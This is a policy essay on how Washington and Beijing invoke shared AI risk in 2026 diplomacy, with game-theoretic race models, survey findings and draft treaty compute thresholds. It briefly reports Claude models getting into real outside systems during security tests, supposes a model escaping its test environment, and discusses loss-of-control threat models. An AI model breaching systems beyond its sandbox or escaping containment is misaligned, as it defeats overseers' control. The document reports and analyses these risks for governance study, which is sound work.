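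The clearest official statement came on 15 September 2026, when Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that no single country or company could develop effective solutions on its own, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He called for safeguards to stop AI "from getting out of control" and described the UN as the "main channel" for governing it.

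The OSCE texts describe interdependence in terms of harm, while Guo claims that nobody can solve the problem alone. Guo's claim leads more directly to a demand, because someone then has to convene everybody, and Beijing wants the UN to do it. The UN suits China well because China can expect support there from the many developing countries that want access to AI, and because the United States found almost no allies there when it opposed the scientific panel.

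Three days later, the demand about chips appeared in the newspaper Global Times. *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* (2026) first describes risks as "inherently shared by all humanity", then accuses "certain forces in Washington" of hyping a "China AI threat" to justify chip controls and "technological blockades". It also accuses leading American companies of using the same fears to keep competitors out. Guo's reported remarks had mentioned neither chips nor blockades. Officials may have wanted to keep the mood pleasant for Xi's visit to Washington the following week, and so left the complaint to a commentator whose words did not commit them to anything.

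Shared danger supports Beijing's case for involving the UN better than its case against chip controls. Involving the UN is reasonable because some of the dangers are global, though only a few countries could do much to prevent them at the source. More chips for Chinese companies would mean more developers at the frontier and more places where an accident could happen, so a government worried only about accidents might want those companies to have fewer chips. Beijing can reply that a country cut off from chip supplies has little reason to open its laboratories to anyone, and that Chinese companies will reach the frontier anyway with Chinese chips. That is a decent argument for including chips in a bargain, but it doesn't show that the controls themselves make AI more dangerous.

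### The calls to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reports that leading companies had disclosed a series of incidents over the previous month, including four in which Anthropic's Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests.

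Beijing was unreceptive. On 14 September Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound governance. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, and most other coverage presented the response as a dismissal. Guo did not refuse outright in the words Chen quotes, but when a reporter asked him about the slowdown again the next day, he talked about regulation and safeguards and did not address the pace of development.

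Beijing did see risks in AI. Rao reports that China's minister of state security had just published an essay on six principal risks from AI, including one to the security of the political regime.

The terms of the proposal explain much of why China refused, even though a pause by the leading American companies would have helped Chinese companies catch up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a slowdown, but said that democracies should slow only as far as they could while preserving the American lead over China, according to a Reuters report that Chen cites. To a Chinese official, this proposal would have made the race safer for the United States, which was ahead. If China had joined while the chip controls stayed in place, it would have been agreeing to remain behind.

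Xin Qiang, a scholar of the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Chen that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing advantages. That is a fair objection to Amodei's version, but it would not hold against a limit that applied equally to both countries, and Beijing did not propose such a limit.

### Washington: shared risks and staying ahead

American administrations of both parties have described AI as dangerous and insisted on leading in it. The Biden administration signed the Bletchley declaration about two weeks after tightening its chip export controls. The Trump administration has been more open about putting American leadership first.

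On 13 September 2026 Trump likened critics of AI to "very negative forces" who were imagining things that would not happen. According to Chen, he also said that whoever won the race "wins". That is close to the opposite of the shared-catastrophe framing. The next day the Associated Press reported that he had called the fear of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Early in November, according to Reuters, he said that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but that the United States opposed any form of "robust regulation".

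Trump's position changed less than the quotations suggest. He had already mentioned guardrails on 13 September, a day before the "hoax" remark. Over the autumn he became willing to admit more danger, but his condition that America must stay ahead of China remained the same. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, took a similar position. Chen, citing the news site Axios, reports that Johnson accepted the need for guardrails, warned against losing the lead to China, and said that Congress would not lead the way on regulating AI safety.

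Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who runs the talks with China, came closest to the language of shared danger. In one sentence of a statement to Curi and Caputo (2026), reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, he said that the United States "remains the leader in AI" and that it was open to discussing ways of "avoiding shared risks" and preventing the two countries' systems from splitting apart.

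Two months later he went further. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his view that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks.

Whether a lead makes anyone safer depends on the danger. Bessent has a point when the danger is cyberattacks, because the side with the better model can find and repair its own weaknesses first. His argument fails for loss of control, since the country with the most capable system is the most likely to lose control of it. A better version of the argument, which resembles Amodei's, is that a country with a comfortable lead has time to stop and test. But this makes the country safer only if it gives up some of its lead to do so, and Curi and Caputo report that the administration has flatly rejected calls to slow down, citing the race with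 China.

### What the two governments have agreed

Biden and Xi agreed to an official dialogue on AI in San Francisco in November 2023, and the first round took place in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. Diplomats and national security staff ran it. The two sides published separate summaries, which reported that the Americans had raised Chinese misuse of AI, and that the Chinese had protested against American restrictions and named the UN as the main channel for AI governance. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

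The talks resumed under Trump. When he visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Specialists consulted by Stanford's DigiChina project were unsure whether the new channels would prove useful (*What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*).

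On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. The proposal left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Beijing had accepted it by the end of Xi's visit to Washington five days later.

Beijing's commentators had been tying shared risk to the chip controls all month, but its negotiators then agreed to an alert channel without either side announcing a concession on chips. That is the most encouraging fact in the record. In early 2022, Moscow had refused to make a similar separate agreement, insisting that its security proposals be treated as a single package.

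The agreement is limited, though. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official versions, which differ in one notable way.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
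| Alert channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence." The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government kept "AI" in its own text. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system that far outperforms humans at nearly everything, and by most accounts none exists yet. Anyone who read the American text in that sense could conclude that the channel covers nothing that has happened so far. Nobody seems to intend this reading, and adding one line to the text would prevent it.

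Neither government has defined an incident either, so for now each side decides for itself what is worth reporting. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. This vagueness is tolerable at the start, because an alert is somewhat embarrassing for the sender and obliges the receiver to do nothing, but it would be a poor basis for a stronger arrangement.

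The choice of negotiators may matter more. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the New York discussion of AI as part of consultations on "economic and trade issues", and Curi and Caputo list rare earths on the same agenda. Bessent and He can reach agreements because they have their leaders' attention and many concessions to offer. But because the same talks cover AI and trade, either government could suspend AI alerts over a tariff dispute.

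Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The market-news site BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but it did not list them. It also reported that Washington had tightened its chip controls again just before the meeting.

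The next day Bessent made a more definite announcement, that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. But in the Reuters account he described the agreement's scope in three ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. An automated system that shoots down an incoming missile would break the first version and probably comply with the other two. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. The Lima statement was clearer because it covered only nuclear weapons.

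### A short list of dangers

Some analysts think Washington and Beijing should agree on a few extreme dangers and leave the rest of AI policy alone. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy reprinted from Forbes, makes this case and describes a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank. It identifies four dangers that recur in many countries' policies:

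- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or on nuclear command systems
- help for terrorists in making biological or chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation on a very large scale
- autonomous systems that their operators cannot predict or control

The Strategic Foresight Group would apply the rules only to the most powerful models, roughly those whose training took 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations and whose abilities go well beyond those of earlier models. GCSP's article finds similar thresholds in South Korean rules, in a framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee, and in a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress. The article also proposes that companies report critical incidents within about 72 hours.

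A short list of specific risks avoids the weakness of a general principle, because nobody can stretch "help for terrorists in making a pathogen" to cover a rival's alliances. But GCSP's heading, "The four risks nobody disputes", is too strong. The article calls the fourth risk the most debated, and Trump dismissed the extreme form of that risk as a hoax ten weeks after publication.

Agreeing on manipulation would be even harder. China's state security minister counts threats to the political regime among the dangers of AI. A Chinese official could therefore class an American chatbot's answers about the 1989 Tiananmen protests as manipulation, while an American negotiator would call them free speech. On cyberattacks, each government is partly worried about the other, as Bessent's complaint about Chinese models shows.

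That leaves biological and chemical weapons as the strongest candidate. Bessent told CNBC in May 2026 that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to GCSP's article. The danger comes from third parties, as it did with North Korea's nuclear programme, and neither government benefits from letting it grow. American and Chinese experts have shared concerns about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks in an unofficial dialogue that has run for years alongside the official one (Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026)).

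China and the United States are closer to agreement on loss of control than the list suggests, at least in words. Xi and Guo both speak of keeping AI under human control, though Trump has conceded less in public about runaway systems. The experts would find it harder to identify something the two governments could do about the risk.

### Do they act on it at home?

One way to tell whether a government invokes shared AI risk out of conviction or for leverage is to ask whether it would make the same demand if AI posed no danger. Beijing would certainly still want chips, and Washington would still want to be ahead. Another way is to look at what each government requires of its own companies.

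| Statement | Conduct at home | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| China: AI must stay under human control | Official guidelines call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response; safety frameworks recommend tests | Matches fairly well, though much of it is advice |
| China: no country can solve this alone, so the UN should lead | Supports UN talks while promoting its own AI organisation and bilateral partnerships | Partly leverage |
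| China: shared risks discredit chip controls | Nothing corresponds to it | Leverage |
| United States: open to talks on avoiding shared risks | Voluntary access to new models before release, built around cybersecurity | Matches in part |
| United States: the American lead protects against dangerous models | Export controls, and no slowdown to use the lead for testing | Mostly competition |
| Both: humans should decide on major military action | The Pentagon already asks for human judgement; neither side has explained how the pledge will work | Sincere perhaps, and cheap |

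China has done more on paper about AI risk than its critics tend to acknowledge. The authorities released the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, with an updated classification of risks and new technical recommendations. According to GCSP's article, the Shanghai AI Lab, working with the safety consultancy Concordia, requires tests for extreme dangers before release. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have also been legally required to pass a security assessment. But much of that assessment concerns political content, which is the risk Beijing polices most firmly and one that other governments don't share.

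Openly released models complicate the language of shared risk. In the summer of 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that anyone can download, and Chen and Gu present it as a national achievement. No government can recall such a model if it turns out to help someone build a weapon. American companies also release open models, though their most capable ones are closed. Bessent expected the September talks to cover both open and closed models, and open models are where acting on his "shared risks" would require Beijing to give something up.

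The United States has done less at the federal level. In June 2026 Trump signed an order for a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The order rejects mandatory licensing. It is consistent with what Washington tells Beijing about cyberattacks, but does much less about loss of control. States have firmer rules. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and New York requires reports within about 72 hours. But in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

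On military AI, a Pentagon directive from 2012, updated in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so the Shenzhen understanding added little to what US policy already required. The understanding is in tension with the administration's dispute with Anthropic. The Next Web reports that the dispute began when the company sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The administration may have objected only to a supplier setting military policy, which is compatible with keeping humans in charge, but China's leaders cannot know whether that was its reason.

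These domestic rules also determine whether the alert channel can work, because a government can only warn its rival about incidents it knows of. GCSP's article describes Chinese frameworks that require companies to report serious incidents quickly, but the American reporting duties it lists are set by California and New York. If a model at an American company escaped its test environment, California officials might learn of it before Bessent did.

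## Whether AI risk framings would go the way of indivisible security

Chinese and American officials now talk about shared AI risk much as Russia and Western governments talked about indivisible security. Whether talks on AI will end as badly depends on how alike the two cases are. Game theorists have studied the AI race closely, but apparently without drawing on the European dispute.

### Five features compared

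The table compares the agreements on what the parties share, who judges a breach, whether the text ranks clauses that can conflict, whether anyone can check compliance, and who gains from reading the text broadly.

| Agreement | What is shared | Who judges a breach | Conflicting clauses ranked? | Can anyone check? | Who gains from a broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European security texts | The danger of war, though each state's strength alarms others | The state that feels threatened | No | Troop numbers yes, the no-expense rule no | A state that wants to limit its neighbours' alliances |
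| INF Treaty | The danger of nuclear war | The two parties, from what inspectors saw | Little to rank, since one ban covered both | Yes, until 2001 | Hardly anyone, since it named missile ranges |
| Montreal Protocol | Loss of the ozone layer | The parties together, from reported figures | Yes, with poorer countries' extra time as a written exception | Yes | Hardly anyone, since it lists the chemicals |
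| Pandemic Agreement | Infection, though vaccines protect whoever has them | A committee that can only recommend | No, but an annex must settle the exchange | Mostly by self-reporting | Both the countries seeking vaccines and those seeking pathogen data |
| AI declarations | Loss of control and some kinds of misuse | Each government or company, for itself | No, safety and access to AI stand side by side | Not yet | The leader, to stay ahead, and the follower, to get chips |

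Apart from what is shared, the AI declarations look much more like the European texts than like the missile or ozone agreements. The pandemic agreement is somewhere in between.

The last column probably matters more than negotiators tend to assume. "At the expense of the security of other States" can cover an alliance, a missile shield or a trade sanction, and "shared AI risk" can cover a training run, an export control or a chatbot's answers about politics. Governments usually want a broad reading only until it applies to their own conduct. Kvartalnov, who sympathises with Russia's complaint about inequality, concludes that fully implementing indivisible security would not necessarily be in Russia's interest.

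The table cannot prove that these features caused the European outcome, because anyone choosing them already knows what that outcome was.

### The case for the parallel

If an AI accident in one country could ruin all the others, every government has a legitimate interest in what the others build. The most capable developer is the most likely source of such an accident, so a country that is behind concludes that the leader must slow down or share control. The leader replies that its rival is less careful, so everyone is safer if the leader stays ahead. Each side can therefore use the same true premise to argue for limits on the other.

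Sincere advocates of cooperation can slip into this too. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a short forum post supporting a joint international AI programme, begins with the danger that advanced AI could escape control or be used for coercion. It then warns that any front-runner "quickly becomes a perceived threat" to states without adequate assurances. The phrase is close to the perception-based trigger in Russia's draft agreement with NATO.

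Writers in China and the United States already favour different parts of the argument. A paper from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that calling AI a race puts speed first, makes it politically awkward to share information, and leads people to overlook new risks. This is a good point about safety, but the same paper stresses that supply chains, talent and research cross borders, which is also an argument against American chip controls.

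In Washington, the story of an AI race with China is itself persuasive. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* traces this story mainly to the technology industry and the defence establishment, whose interests it serves. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The Transformer article acknowledges that some people who tell this story believe it, while others want government contracts or looser regulation.

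The law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how governments all profess support for "responsible AI" in diplomacy but defer or dilute concrete limits because each fears losing the lead. The G7's reporting scheme for advanced models, for example, is voluntary so that no country has to hold back its own industry. European governments put off acting on the interdependence claim in much the same way.

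### The case against it

The best reply to the comparison with indivisible security is that European states were arguing about relative security. Allied tanks in Estonia make Estonia safer by making a Russian attack harder, and no arrangement of those tanks would reassure both countries equally. By contrast, runaway AI would harm its builder too, so a government that took the danger seriously would hold back for its own sake, without needing a rule about other countries' security.

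In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) develop this argument for states that care most about their own survival. Racing makes strategic sense only if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and in that case the risks of war and loss of control are highest. They call the result a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers joint restraint to a race but will race if it expects the other to.

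Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that advocates of racing underestimate its downsides and overestimate the benefits of winning. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most or all of the mental work people do.) Advocates mainly want to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, but an agreement that restrains the rival would also do that.

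This reply is right about runaway AI, but governments could agree about human extinction and still quarrel over everything short of it. Nuclear war would also have ruined whoever started it, and European governments never disagreed that it would be a disaster, but they quarrelled over who would be better placed short of war.

Governments could have such quarrels over the misuse of AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let one nuclear power disarm another. He worries more that it would put biological, chemical and radiological weapons within reach of individuals and small groups. Even governments that share this worry would not lose equally, since a country with good disease surveillance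 and its own vaccine factories would lose less in an engineered pandemic than one without them. A government that uses AI for cyberattacks may lose nothing from this misuse until its rival catches up.

With military advantage, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the European problem returns in full. This would matter less if governments could deal with runaway AI separately from military competition. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection, doubt that they can. They place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are deeply integrated and often work identically, so inspectors would have to see economic and military secrets. A cap on training runs, meant to prevent loss of control, would also cap a rival's military power, and the rival cannot tell which effect the government proposing the cap wants.

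### A race between two states

In a small model, much depends on each government's estimate of the danger. Two rival states each decide whether to race for the most capable AI or hold back. If only one races, it gains an edge worth 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, neither gets ahead. Each state that races adds *q* to the probability of a catastrophe, in which each state would lose 1,000.

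Racing improves a state's position by 10 whatever its rival does, from 0 to 10 or from −10 to 0. It also adds 1,000 × *q* to the state's own expected loss. So the state does better by racing if *q* is below 1 per cent and by showing restraint if *q* is above that. The table gives one state's expected result at two estimates of *q*.

| This state | Its rival | If *q* is 0.5% | If *q* is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
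| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Holds back | 5 | −40 |
| Holds back | Races | −15 | −60 |
| Races | Races | −10 | −100 |

If both states estimate the risk at 0.5 per cent, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and each ends up at −10, although both would have preferred to hold back together. If both estimate it at 5 per cent, neither races, and they hardly need a treaty.

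Suppose that one state estimates 0.5 per cent and the other 5 per cent. The first races and the second holds back. The cautious state thinks it has lost 60 because of its rival's programme. The racing state puts that loss at only 15 and attributes most of it to ordinary competition. As in the quarrel over the missile shield, the two governments can disagree about the harm without either of them lying.

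Both could also sign a declaration that AI may cause catastrophic harm, since even a 0.5 per cent chance of losing 1,000 fits that description. Shared language therefore changes what they do only if it makes their estimates converge above 1 per cent. If they settle on 0.5 per cent, both race. They could still gain from an agreement to hold back, but only if each could check that the other was complying, because each would be tempted to cheat.

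Real estimates differ by more than this. Trump's word "hoax" implies a figure near zero. According to the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 2,700 researchers. Between 38 and 51 per cent of them, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster on this scale, and the rest put it lower.

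The disagreement also makes a bargain possible. The racing state expects to gain only 5 by racing, while the cautious state expects to avoid a loss of 60 if its rival stops. Any payment worth between 5 and 60, perhaps in chips or access to models, would leave both better off by their own estimates. But a government that expects to be paid for stopping has a reason to say it isn't worried.

Uneven losses change the threshold, which in this model equals the edge divided by what the racing state itself would lose. The next table shows this with illustrative figures.

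| Danger | Loss to the racing state | Racing pays if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway AI | 1,000 | 1% |
| An engineered pathogen, for a well-prepared state | 500 | 2% |
| Cyberattacks that mostly hit other countries | 100 | 10% |
| Military advantage, with no accident | 0 | Any figure |

The rival's loss does not enter into the calculation. The no-expense rule was an attempt to make governments count it.

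### What the model leaves out

The figures of 10 and 1,000 are invented, and the answer depends heavily on their ratio. A similar calculation in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also gives a threshold of about 1 per cent if doom is 99 times as bad as winning is good. With a ratio of nine to one, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. A commenter objected that leaders may value winning far more than this, since superintelligence could let them live more or less indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The post's author doubted that government leaders think this way but conceded that the heads of AI companies might.

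In the model, falling behind is also exactly as bad as getting ahead is good. If falling behind instead meant a loss of 50, a state would join a race already under way at any estimate below 5 per cent, but would start one only below 1 per cent. Between those figures, each state would do what it expected the other to do, which is the trust dilemma Katzke and Futerman describe. Reassurance would help in that range.

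The two states also act once, at the same moment, and each sees what the other does. There are no companies, no third countries and no disputes inside a government. The most important assumption is that a second racer adds as much danger as the first.

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that one hurried developer is enough to create the full risk. The country that reaches AGI first gets a larger prize than the other, and both suffer a shared harm if either cuts corners to go faster. Suppose the prizes are 100 and 60, and a cautious country facing a hasty one has a one-in-four chance of coming first. If the other country is cautious, haste raises a country's expected prize from 80 to 90. If the shared harm is below 10, both hurry. If it is above 10, neither has a reason to hurry first, but if one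 does, the other should follow, because it will suffer the harm anyway and caution would only lower its expected prize. Restraint is then possible, but it depends on each country trusting the other not to hurry.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that Washington and Beijing could be brought to cooperate by a "common shared assessment" that the danger outweighs the prize, along with ways to verify each other's actions. Their model gives both countries the same assessment from the start. They list differing perceptions among its limitations, and this is the limitation that matters most for whether shared language works.

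Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the most pessimistic conclusion, that making the disaster worse does not slow the race. In Tan's model the race is already under way, the winner takes nearly everything, and a failed system ruins winner and loser alike. Holding back does not protect a player from its rival's mistake, so the catastrophe counts equally whether the player races or holds back, and it cancels out of the decision. A worse disaster only increases the number of cases in which players race even though the bet is bad for them. Tan expects that smaller disasters would not stop the race either.

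If Tan is right, the shared-catastrophe framing fails even when everyone believes it. But the result depends on the rival racing regardless and on the loser getting almost nothing. The first assumption is close to how Washington and Beijing talk about each other. The second is more doubtful, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, and Tan's own remedies include sharing the winner's prize and making developers liable for harm. So a promise to share the benefits might restrain a race that a warning about the dangers would not. RAND's Root (2026) is more hopeful, finding in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that accumulating shared risks could create conditions for cooperation against proliferation.

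A second racer seems more likely than not to add at least some danger, because either hurried laboratory could have an accident and each puts pressure on the other. Miles Brundage, in the RAND collection, says companies already cut corners on safety and security because of such rivalry. If so, Tan's cancellation is only partial, and the size of the danger still matters somewhat.

### Leaders, laggards and secrets

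Roussel and colleagues drop the assumption that the two states are equal. In their model, each state chooses between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. There are four possible outcomes, depending on how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be: both pause, both race, each does what it expects the other to do, or the leader pauses while the laggard races. The last outcome is a problem for advocates of restraint, because the leader's caution gives the laggard a chance to catch up.

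They argue that a moratorium on superintelligence is becoming more plausible because perceptions of the danger are rising. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. Much of their evidence that perceptions are rising comes from open letters and American opinion polls, which are weak evidence of how Chinese or American officials weigh the risk.

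*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a simpler calculation of how confident of winning a defector would have to be. It assumes that winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as keeping an agreement, and that the race carries at least a 10 per cent chance of doom. If losing and doom are both worth nothing, defecting is worthwhile only when 0.9 × 1.5 × the chance of winning exceeds 1, so the chance of winning must exceed about 74 per cent. A government may well be that far ahead at some point, and its signature would matter most to an agreement.

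The most detailed of these models, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is about companies. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities outrun safety. When the risk is low, the firms only race. When it is high enough, racing at full speed in all circumstances is no longer stable, but "pacing" is, meaning roughly that the leader waits for safety to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may either race or pace, and one firm cannot bring about joint pacing just by slowing down, since a rival that races regardless will take its lead. Faster safety research helps, partly because a firm then gives up less growth by pacing.

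Fudenberg and Koh then assume the firms can hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them. In the middle range of risk, pacing survives only if the delay is short, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before anyone reacts. At high enough risk, pacing survives any delay. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. However, their model assumes everyone knows how dangerous it is for capabilities to get a given distance ahead of safety, and the governments disagree about that.

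### How people respond to talk of shared danger

Researchers have tested such language mostly on members of the public. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a survey experiment GovAI published in 2019, Americans read one of three short articles about an AI arms race with China, or no article. One article urged the United States to stay ahead. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning and quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

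Only the Musk article had a clear effect, a 27 per cent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. None of the three articles clearly increased support for cooperation, and the appeal to common humanity changed little, although it came with the same warning of war. The experiment changed the speaker and the message together, so the appeal may have weakened the warning, or readers may have found Musk more persuasive than Hawking. Respondents who wanted cooperation did not always see it as an alternative to competition, and 29 per cent of them also wanted more military investment.

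Fear of AI can even go with support for its military use. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. People who saw more risk in AI were more willing to let the military use it, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. One explanation they offer is the security dilemma, in which people who think AI is dangerous and expect rivals to have it conclude that their own side needs it too. Another is that people who see AI as powerful rate both its benefits and its risks highly. A survey taken at one time cannot show which explanation is right, but the finding is a reason to doubt that frightened publics will demand restraint.

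Other polls show more support for regulation at home. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that a majority of American voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter AI rules even if that meant losing the lead to China. In the cross-national survey *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people who thought AI was riskier more strongly favored putting safety before innovation. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules to national ones, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. So people who want AI safety may still not want to share control of it with a rival country.

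Experiments on climate change come closer to the problem governments face. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), players who feared crossing a dangerous threshold almost always cooperated to avoid it, even when they were unsure how bad the consequences would be. Uncertainty about where the threshold lay harmed cooperation far more.

In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell tested whether a warning could repair that damage. Groups of five started with 40 tokens each and paid some into a common fund over ten rounds. If a group fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90 per cent of what they had left. In the team's earlier experiment, a mid-game warning more than doubled the chance of avoiding disaster when it removed 90 per cent of the uncertainty, but had no effect when it removed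 70 per cent. In the new experiment, with 750 participants, the warnings also revealed that the threshold was closer than the players had thought, which made the target tougher. Groups that received a warning paid in more than groups left with the original, vaguer information, but not significantly more than groups that had known of the tougher, uncertain target from the start.

These players had no rival to beat and all faced the same loss, so the games make agreement on AI look easier than it is. Even so, the results suggest that researchers might do more good by shifting some effort from describing how terrible an AI catastrophe would be to finding out which capabilities would make one likely. Players coped with not knowing how large the loss would be, but they did much worse when they did not know what threshold would trigger it. Governments cannot yet say at what level of capability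 people would lose control of an AI system.

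## Drafting AI safety commitments that resist rival readings

Because no one knows what level of capability is dangerous, most drafters of AI agreements limit something they can count, usually training compute. This is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, and they require thousands of expensive chips made in very few factories.

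An agreement can use compute as a measurable trigger, but its drafters still have to choose the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found suggested thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order set one at 10²⁶.

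### From a shared danger to a duty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the fullest text, a draft treaty of fifteen articles. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for a halt. In the preamble, the parties are "alarmed by the prospect" that superintelligence would kill everyone, and in Article I they promise not to build it.

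On its own, that promise would be nearly as hard to apply as the no-expense rule. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody can safely test for that. Scher and colleagues therefore have the parties presume that any developer that exceeds the treaty's limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, whatever it says about its intentions.

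The draft would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave training below 10²² unrestricted. Existing models could receive no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. Sixteen H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take roughly a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. The draft allows people to keep up to the equivalent of sixteen H100s unmonitored, because a hobbyist is unlikely to break the rules by accident and a secret project of that size would be very slow.

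Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty as a list of provisions, not a full legal text. National AI safety institutes would choose a compute threshold, and every model above it would undergo audits. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to ensure that its development paused. *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, a post by Existential Risk Observatory, the non-profit where two of the three authors work, names loss of control as one such risk. The threshold therefore determines only which models are audited, while any pause depends on the institutes' judgement of the risk.

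The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a petition of a few paragraphs signed by more than 200 prominent people, lists dangers and then asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. That deadline is less than four weeks away. Guterres's more recent call, reported in Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), would give governments another year.

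| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty | Training above 10²² FLOP needs approval, and above 10²⁴ it is illegal | Training above a limit that safety institutes choose | Crossing a line that governments have yet to define |
| Who decides | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | Safety institutes | Left open |
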